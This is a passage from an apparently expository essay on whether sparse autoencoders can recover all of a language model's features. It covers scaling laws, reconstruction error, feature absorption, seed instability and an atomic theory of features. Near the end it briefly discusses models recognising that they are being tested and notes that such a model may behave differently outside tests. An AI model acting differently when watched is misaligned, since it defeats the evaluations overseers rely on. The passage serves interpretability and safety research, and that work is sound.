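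If the first explanation is right, training a complete dictionary would take an extremely large amount of compute. Assuming each feature must appear a fixed number of times in an autoencoder's training data, the data must grow in proportion to the number of elements. Compute is proportional to the data times the number of elements, so it grows with the square of the number of elements. A billion live elements is about 83 times as many as 12 million, so the compute would rise about 7,000 times. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for GPT-4 grew more slowly, as the number of elements to the power 0.65. That would reduce the increase to about 1,500 times, but they expected the trend to break down for larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

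### The long tail

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but suspected that it was orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found. In a note for the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), their co-author Chris Olah gave an informal argument for this. The dictionary had elements for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter, since they might be the great majority of all features and yet be so rare that nobody could ever find them without a much more efficient method. The argument has the same weakness as the borough test, since a model might represent a coffee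 shop by combining more general features.

Such a tail could contain most of a layer's features but account for only a small share of its activity. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has a billion features and that their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common feature is active a tenth as often as the most common. (Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern.) The sum of 1/rank over the first n ranks is about ln n + 0.58, which is 17.9 for 34 million features and 21.3 for a billion. The 34 million most common features would then account for 17.9/21.3, or about 84%, of all activity, although they make up only 3.4% of the features.

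Those 34 million features could explain most of the layer's activity on a typical page, but another 966 million would still be missing. Researchers could not tell how many features are missing by measuring the share of activity that a dictionary covers. If the layer had ten billion features instead of one billion, the same 34 million would still supply about 76% of the activity.

The share is much more sensitive to how quickly the frequencies fall. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the elements of two published Gemma dictionaries by how often they were active. Between about the 100th and the 10,000th element, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other, both slower than 1/rank. If the frequencies of a billion features followed the −0.74 power at every rank, the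 34 million most common features would account for only about 41% of the activity.

### The error that remains

If a dictionary lacks some features, the rebuilt representations should contain errors, and these should shrink as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that the error on GPT-4 followed the formula

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where L is the unexplained share of the variance and C is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The first term is a floor that never falls, so 9% of the variance would remain unexplained with any amount of compute.

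They fitted another formula to autoencoders trained until they stopped improving. With 32 active elements per token and n elements in total, it is approximately

L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

The predicted error is then about 0.30 for 16 million elements and 0.25 for a billion, and the floor accounts for 0.20 in both cases. This extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries used for the fit, but it suggests that a much larger dictionary would remove only a small part of the error. Raising the number of active elements to 512 lowers the floor slightly, to about 0.16.

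The floor can't be absolute. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have an element for every possible representation and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active element. Such a dictionary would be useless for understanding the model. For dictionaries of realistic size, they suggest the floor comes from parts of the representation that have no sparse structure, such as noise.

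Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error x − x̂ from the representation x. They called the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A linear probe can often read the strength from x, so missing features should contribute mainly to the linear error. The autoencoder's encoder is not linear, so its mistakes with the features it does have should contribute mainly to the nonlinear error.

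The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same number of active elements had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues therefore divided the total error into three parts: absent features, which a larger dictionary could capture; linear error that would remain at any dictionary size; and nonlinear error. In some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

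Other tests gave some support to this division. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two kinds of error separately, the autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. The elements learned from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability than those learned from the nonlinear error. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not simply harmless noise. Replacing the encoder with a more thorough search reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

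It would therefore be wrong to attribute all the remaining error to undiscovered features. The part that does come from them is a share of the variance, which can't be converted into a number of features without knowing how rare they are. Ten million fairly rare features could contribute as much variance as a billion extremely rare ones.

### Curved features

Curved features create the opposite problem. Autoencoders tend to cover a circle with many similar directions, so a dictionary may have more elements than the model has features.

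Michaud and colleagues modelled training as dividing N dictionary elements among the features. If feature i has frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ elements, training minimises Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ is the loss that remains when the feature is active. For a feature that is either on or off, one element reduces the loss as much as any larger number would. The best dictionary then has one element for each of the N most common features, which agrees with the relation between feature frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet.

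Each additional dictionary element assigned to a curved feature may still help a little. Suppose that the loss on every feature i is Lᵢ = nᵢ^(−β), where nᵢ is the number of elements assigned to it, and that feature frequency is proportional to rank^(−(1 + α)). The total loss is lowest when one more element would reduce it by the same amount wherever it went, so common features receive more elements than rare ones. If β is greater than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary size N, but if β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features.

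A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were either on or off. A dictionary of 100 million elements found only 3 million features, because most of the elements represented the curved one.

It is unclear whether this happens in real dictionaries. In tests on artificial data, Michaud and colleagues found that a dictionary could use at least 10,000 elements on some hollow spheres while the loss kept falling. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would for a feature that varies in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two elements per dimension, so a circle would use only four. The researchers consider the case with varying distances more realistic.

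They also looked for direct signs of the problem. Elements that cover a curve densely should have nearly parallel arrows, but very few elements in the Gemma dictionaries had neighbours that close. In the one dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They infer values of about 0.5 to 0.7 from measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, but the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α is less than any positive β, which suggests the harmless case. But the slopes describe dictionary elements, whose frequencies may differ from those of the features. There is little evidence so far that curved features greatly inflate the counts for language models.

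There is better evidence that curvature contributes to the remaining error. Zaher and colleagues measured how quickly the error falls with dictionary size in all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. The curvature of a layer's set of representations predicted this rate better than the layer's depth did, and curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in the larger model. They could estimate a floor for only six layers. Within each model, the floors were higher in layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension.

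Curvature and dimension tend to rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces to vary them separately. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error left with the largest dictionary, the figures were 23% for dimension and 51% for curvature. Autoencoders rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly, which makes sense because a sum of a few arrows can only form flat pieces, and a curved surface bends away from them.

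The artificial surfaces are the stronger evidence because their dimensions are known. For the Gemma layers, Zaher and colleagues estimated dimension from distances to nearest neighbours, a method that Schulte and Rügamer found unreliable for comparing layers. Both experiments suggest that some of the remaining error would persist even if no features were missing, but neither shows that dictionaries use too many elements for each curved feature.

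### Effective features and unseen ones

Since a dictionary can miss features and can also use several elements for one feature, its number of live elements is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives more weight to the elements a network uses most. They add up each element's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all elements, which gives a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

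F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four elements with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on small networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. The effective number computed from a sparse autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with a value computed directly from the network's weights. They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one part of its second layer, about 21,000 dictionary elements were active at least once, but the effective number was 5,600. (The caption of a graph in the same paper gives 10,000, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

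The result also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. In another small network, when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising across all sizes tested, apparently because the autoencoder split features into ever finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure mainly to compare networks under identical settings.

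An effective number describes how a layer distributes its activity, but it doesn't count all the layer's features. In the illustration with a billion features and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the effective number would be about 500,000 if all features were equally strong when active. If only the 34 million most common features had been found, it would be about 79,000. The effective number is therefore far below the true total even with a perfect dictionary, and lower still if the rare features are missing.

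None of these methods estimates how many features a dictionary has missed. Ecologists can use the number of species they have seen only once or twice in a forest to estimate how many they have not yet seen. This approach is hard to apply to sparse autoencoders, which probably need many examples of a feature before they learn it, so a feature that appeared only once or twice in the training data would leave no recognisable trace in the dictionary.

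## Whether there is one correct list of features

The first premise of the argument for full recovery is that there is a fact about what the factors are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) spelled out what such a fact would involve for the features of a trained network. They call a list of features canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones).

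Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which might fail to find a canonical list of features even if one exists. Poor results from them are therefore not always evidence against such a list.

### Copying elements between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 elements, and also used two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they copied elements into it from a larger one, which they call stitching. The rebuilt representations become more accurate if a copied element adds content that the smaller dictionary lacks, and less accurate if the smaller dictionary already covers that content, because it is then added twice.

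Both cases were common. For example, the 1,536-element dictionary had an element for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-element dictionary had nothing similar. On text that activated this element, squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller dictionary but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 elements, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

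This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a canonical list with thousands of entries would not fit into 768 elements anyway. A more serious problem is that some elements of the larger dictionaries resembled several elements of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this using coloured shapes. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six elements, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine elements, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training that penalises active elements favours the nine combinations, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

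*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for such blends by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on representations. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 new elements. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the direction for the Android operating system into elements for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original element out of five 73% of the time.

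Many elements are therefore not atomic, at least geometrically. But the new elements explained only 55% of the variance in the arrows, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remaining 45%. The test also concerns only the arrows, and two features can have overlapping arrows even if the network never uses the shared part on its own.

### Splitting and absorption

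Feature splitting occurs when one element of a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower elements of a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in *A is for Absorption*. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one element for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Someone looking for "starts with L" can use both, so this kind of splitting does little harm.

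Absorption, in which an element for something specific takes over a more general feature on some tokens, is harder to notice. The same researchers found an element in another Gemma dictionary that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", although a linear probe and the model both got that word's first letter right. The dictionary also had an element for the word "short". Its arrow pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main element's arrow did, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting this element to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its arrow.

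This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular arrows of length 1, and that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. When both are present at strength 1, representing them with two separate elements gives a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two arrows has length √2, so a single element of length 1 in that direction can rebuild the same representation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general element then needs to be active only when the general feature occurs without the specific one.

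Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. An autoencoder with four elements recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder merged the two as predicted but still recovered the other two perfectly. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active elements did not solve the problem. The first-letter detectors missed many cases when few elements were active and gave more false alarms when many were.

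Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether elements combine as units should. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" to "This is a shovel" should add elements without removing those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences of phrases by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and compared the elements active on the noun. The set of active elements changed far more than people judge the concept to change. On artificial data, elements did combine as expected when the dictionary was wide enough. The result on the phrases may reflect a flaw in the elements, but the network may also represent "shovel" differently after an adjective, since it has to predict the words that follow.

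### Different random seeds

If there is a unique list and autoencoders find it, training twice should give the same elements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the elements of the two dictionaries to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible. (The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) They counted an element as shared if it had the same partner when they compared arrows as when they compared probes, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

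Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their elements for a layer of Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 elements each, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. The share of unmatched elements fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the elements in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses many intelligible features.

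The overlap fell as the researchers added elements to the dictionaries or allowed more to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep only the k strongest elements. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap between smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty. The most frequently active elements usually appeared in all nine dictionaries.

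Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the representations rather than a universal list of what the model uses. That is a reasonable way to treat any one dictionary, but a universal list could still exist. If a layer has far more rare features than a dictionary can hold, two runs could find different genuine features.

### Dictionaries with nearly random arrows

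Researchers can use data with known features to test whether autoencoders miss a correct list when one exists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features at random in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 elements and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, the design that keeps only the k strongest elements for each input recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

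The researchers then gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The researchers had written the list of features themselves, so a correct list existed and the designs still missed most of it. Disagreement between real dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that no correct list exists.

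The second half of the study asked whether the usual tests would reveal such a failure in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which every arrow had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction. The restricted versions scored almost as well:

| Test | Fully trained | Arrows kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
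| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions of elements | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one element | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Arrows kept "near random" could still learn a great deal. If r is the random starting arrow and t is any target perpendicular to it, the arrow 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, whereas two random arrows in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Dictionaries whose arrows could not move at all did clearly worse at explaining variance (0.58) and editing facts (about 0.6), but they still matched the trained ones at detecting concepts in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. But the results mean that good scores on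 these tests are poor evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

### When an autoencoder can recover the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the question mathematically for a simplified autoencoder that has no biases and uses each arrow as its own probe. If the arrows of the true features form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, they are an optimal solution, but the strengths can still be wrong.

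The errors arise because two features that point in opposite directions along the same coordinate partly cancel when both are active. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0, so a third feature with its own coordinate and a strength of 0.5 appears to be the strongest. Cui and colleagues proved that in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one active feature, the true dictionary is the unique optimum and gives the right strengths.

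Real text surely does not meet that condition. In the example, however, true strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same representation, so no method could tell the two cases apart. With more dimensions, sparse coding can also recover many features that are active together.

### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) makes the strongest case for a canonical list. It postulates a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, with M arrows, no error, and at most K features active on any input. The arrows must also be spread out enough that two different sets of strengths, each with at most K active features, never give the same or nearly the same representation. The paper calls the M features atoms.

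They then considered rival dictionaries that meet the same conditions and also reproduce every representation exactly. If every set of K atoms occurs together, with sufficiently varied strengths, then:

1. No rival can manage with fewer than K active elements.
2. A rival with M elements, of which at most K are active, is the same dictionary in a different order.
3. A rival with fewer than M elements must allow at least 2K to be active.

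For example, if a layer had a million atoms with at most 100 active on any input, removing even one atom would mean using 200 or more on some inputs.

The case K = 2 shows how the proof works. Representations that use atoms 1 and 2 spread over a plane. A pair of rival elements either spans this plane or accounts for at most a line in it, and a finite number of lines can't contain all the representations, so one rival pair must span the plane. Another rival pair must span the plane of atoms 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along atom 1's arrow, so the two rival pairs share an element, which must have that same arrow. For a smaller rival, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival elements needed to build it. They show that if fewer than 2K rival elements can be active at once, every atom can be paired with a rival element of its own, so the rival can't be smaller.

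The theorem applies only when the atoms' strengths vary separately, so it doesn't conflict with the coloured shapes, where nine elements with one active could represent the same things as six with two active. One arrow can represent both "blue" and "square" if each is either present or absent. But if their strengths vary separately, no single arrow can reproduce both 2 × blue + 3 × square and 3 × blue + 2 × square. The theorem also requires every combination of K atoms to occur, which is impossible if one atom is "poodle" and another is "dog". And it doesn't exclude larger lists with K or more active elements, so the list is unique only among economical ones.

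Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and only approximately optimal, so Peng and colleagues proved a second theorem, the recovery principle. It applies to a dictionary with m elements, K of which can be active at once, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. If each atom often occurs without any given other atom, the dictionary approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. As m grows, this total shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more of the most common atoms.

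This guarantee can be very weak. If frequency falls as 1/rank², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of m. Michaud and colleagues measured a slower decline in one Gemma dictionary, where frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74. If the frequencies of a billion atoms fell at that rate, the atoms beyond the 131,072nd would together be about 760 times as frequent as the most common atom, and the theorem would in practice guarantee nothing. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

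A third theorem allows for hierarchies in which a child atom, such as "poodle", occurs only with its parent, "dog". A large enough dictionary has elements that are active in the same places as the parent and each child, but the arrows are no longer unique. If a is the parent's arrow and b the child's, with strengths s and t, then

sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

for any λ. With a positive λ, both descriptions have the same elements active on the same inputs, so the data do not favour either. Hierarchies are everywhere in language, so even on the atomic theory the canonical list would often specify when a feature is active but not its exact direction.

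### Tests on two embedding models

The atomic theory makes three predictions that go against the usual view of splitting and instability. Peng and colleagues tested them on two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on 90 million texts.

In the first test, most elements of the 4,096-element dictionaries persisted in larger ones. Of their arrows, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing where elements were active, instead of their arrows, gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. More common elements were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

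They then trained dictionaries with 16,384 elements on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Depending on which two collections were compared, 26% to 59% of the elements matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none did.

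The last prediction is that general features lost to splitting return in still larger dictionaries. Suppose a family has three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has one element for the family, it will use that element for all pets. With two elements, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which leaves no element that is active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can have one element for each atom, including "pet". Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for text beginning with the letter "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the share of cases, for four two-letter beginnings, in which the best element for "a" was active.

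| Elements | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Across letter prefixes, places and biological species, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 elements had the best average recovery at every level of the hierarchy. But the largest dictionaries could use 128 active elements, while those with up to 4,096 elements could use only 32. When the researchers allowed the small dictionaries as many active elements as the largest, the dip in the recovery of "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active elements.

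### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. The atomic theory predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete and rare features will vary between dictionaries, and both sides find that common features are the most stable. About 70% of 4,096 elements is only about 2,900, or 2% of the size of the largest dictionary. The elements of the largest dictionary have not been tested for persistence in a larger one.

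The choice of sparsity may explain more. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had 35 to 44 active elements on average, whatever their size, so under the atomic theory their blends would result from too small a K. Absorption would have the same explanation, because a method that only limits the number of active elements to K does not reward using fewer. This is plausible, but nobody knows K for a real layer, and the theory is hard to refute if any bad result can be attributed to the wrong K. Some evidence also counts against this explanation, since allowing more active elements reduced the agreement between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and produced more false alarms in those of Chanin and colleagues.

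The models also differ. Peng and colleagues studied finished embeddings of whole texts, while nearly all the negative results come from layers inside language models, which produce a vector for every token and pass it on for further computation. An embedding model learns to place texts with similar content close together, which might favour representing a text as a simple sum of its topics. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the inner layers of language models next.

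A match at the 0.7 threshold is too loose to show that an element is an atom. An equal blend of two perpendicular arrows has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each of them, so "blue square" would count as a match for "blue". Two arrows that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can even be perpendicular to each other, so an element could have a match in every larger dictionary without those matches resembling each other. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance, since random arrows in 3,072 dimensions almost never come close to a cosine of 0.7. Peng and colleagues also report results for other thresholds, and the comparison of where elements are active gives some independent support.

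A close geometric match does not show that an element detects the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small network with 22 well-represented features. In the best autoencoder, every feature matched the direction of an element with a cosine of at least 0.9, ignoring the sign, but two of the 22 matching elements were never active when their feature was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, this was true of 17 of the 22. One cause is that two features can point in opposite directions, so an element that detects one of them also counts as a match for the other. On GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching element. One of the seven failed in this way, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

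Persistence is better evidence than a good score on the tests that Korznikov and colleagues criticised, because it is a prediction that could have failed. But patterns common to almost any collection of text could also produce stable elements, whether or not the model uses those elements as units. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from its presence in a representation to its role in the network's computation. The higher claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour, and none of the three tests of the atomic theory does this.

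Agreement between models would also be evidence for one correct list. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for Gemini and Nemotron by where their elements were active. About 11,000 elements (8% of each dictionary) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. Some matches are unlikely to be accidental because the features are as specific as trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, but most elements had no match even at the lower threshold.

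In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of dictionaries and found that the elements most important for describing a representation, those responsible for the largest share of total activity, were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. Their standard for a good dictionary is one element per concept, relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. By that standard, "starts with L" and its two split versions can each belong to a correct list, depending on how finely the user wants to divide the alphabet.

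## What complete and partial recovery each allow an interpreter to claim

A dictionary that misses most of a model's features can still show that a particular feature is present. If an element is active on French text and inactive on everything else, the layer carries information about whether a text is French, whatever else the layer holds. To show that a model has no harmful aim, an interpreter must rule out every form such an aim could take inside the network, which requires either a complete account of the model or a separate argument that covers the unexplained part.

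### Presence and absence

Researchers want to make some claims that need only partial recovery and others that need nearly complete recovery. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praised Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is facing a test. Partial recovery is enough for such work, which needs a usable signal only for that one property. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), hoped to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and to establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Both goals need nearly complete recovery, since a jailbreak might rely on a feature that researchers missed.

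Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. A linear probe can perform poorly on a feature that shares a coordinate with another feature, and the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had no element for many of the London boroughs that the model could list.

Other arguments can sometimes establish absence without a list. A network that receives only a photograph can't represent the photographer's name unless something in the picture reveals it. This argument can't rule out aims, which concern what the network does with its input. Testing can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. If n independent tests reveal no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing none would be only about e⁻³, or 5%. Three million tests without misbehaviour would therefore put the bound at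 about one in a million. But the bound holds only for inputs like those in the tests, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently elsewhere.

A complete list of features would remove the need to guess the right inputs, but the interpreter would also have to know which computations use the features for deceit.

### A scale of claims

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about features. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence that could support each one.

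| Claim | What the researcher has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the layer | A probe that beats guessing |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe with an R² of 0.99 |
| Identification | The recovered direction is the feature's own, up to order, sign and scale | Sparse coding, where its assumptions hold |
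| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the representation | Running a model on a dictionary's output |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Steering, with a check on the pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of experiments that nobody used to build it | A circuit account that passes new tests |

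A circuit is a group of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour.

Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish the ones before it. A probe may read a feature accurately even when the data do not determine the underlying directions, and a reconstruction may preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing how the model computes it.

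Steering is harder to classify than the table suggests. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that a direction can influence the output, but a large intervention might work through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary text. The weekday experiments of Engels and colleagues are better evidence of causal deployment, because moving a day around its circle changed the answer even when everything outside the circle's plane was replaced with its average.

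All six claims concern features that someone has already found. Functional substitution comes closest to supporting a claim that no others exist. If a model restricted to the listed features behaved identically on every possible input, any unlisted features would have no effect on its behaviour. But nobody can check every input, and current dictionaries fall short even on ordinary text, as the large loss of performance in GPT-4 showed.

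### The cost of reading a full list

If someone extracted a complete list of features, people would still have to read it. At one minute each, the 34 million elements of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 570,000 hours, or 280 working years of 2,000 hours. Without the dead elements, they would take 100 working years. A large company could hire 280 people to read the full dictionary in one year, so the reading time alone would not rule this out. A list of a billion features would take more than 8,000 working years.

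Understanding how the elements work together is harder. 34 million elements form nearly 600 trillion pairs, and a reader who knows what each element detects still doesn't know which pairs interact in later layers.

Language models can write the descriptions instead, but the usual measure of their accuracy is not very informative. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, descriptions scored almost as well for a dictionary with nearly random arrows as for a fully trained one. Even a true accuracy of 90% would be poor for a rare feature. If a feature is active in one of 10,000 texts and its description is wrong about 10% of them, the description will produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

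Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, favours a stricter test. A program predicts each feature's activity from its description alone, puts the predictions into the model in place of the real activity, and measures how much worse the model performs. Gao, who also led the study of GPT-4's dictionary, writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests to see any progress.

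### Recovered factors and a person's concepts

The fifth premise of the argument for full recovery, that people can understand the result, can also fail for a single factor. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that whether a representation is interpretable depends on the person interpreting it. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ) to follow an explanation that the patient would not understand.

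They therefore separate disentanglement from alignment. A representation is aligned if its coordinates correspond to the concepts of the person who receives the explanation, which is a stronger requirement than disentanglement. A representation can be disentangled but not aligned when the factors differ from that person's concepts. For example, a method might correctly recover height and weight-for-height percentile, while the user thinks in terms of height and weight.

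The changes that identifiability theorems treat as harmless can also cause problems for a user. Suppose one coordinate encodes the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. It depends on size alone, so it is perfectly disentangled. Yet someone who increased it to enlarge the shape would get a smaller one about half the time.

Training on labelled concepts does not fully solve the problem. One reason is concept leakage, in which a coordinate for one concept also carries information about another. For example, a detector for "has a beak" might give 0.90 for every robin and 0.95 for every crow. Both scores correctly indicate a beak, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the leakage, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Marconato, Passerini and Teso prove that such leakage is a failure of disentanglement. They also point out that labels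 usually come from existing datasets, whose annotators may have used a word differently from the expert who later reads the explanation.

Even a complete list of factors would need to be translated into the concepts each kind of reader uses. The results of Fokkema and colleagues suggest that this can take few labels if every concept matches one recovered coordinate, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. If a concept matches no coordinate, adding labels will not create a match.

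### The case for understanding whole networks

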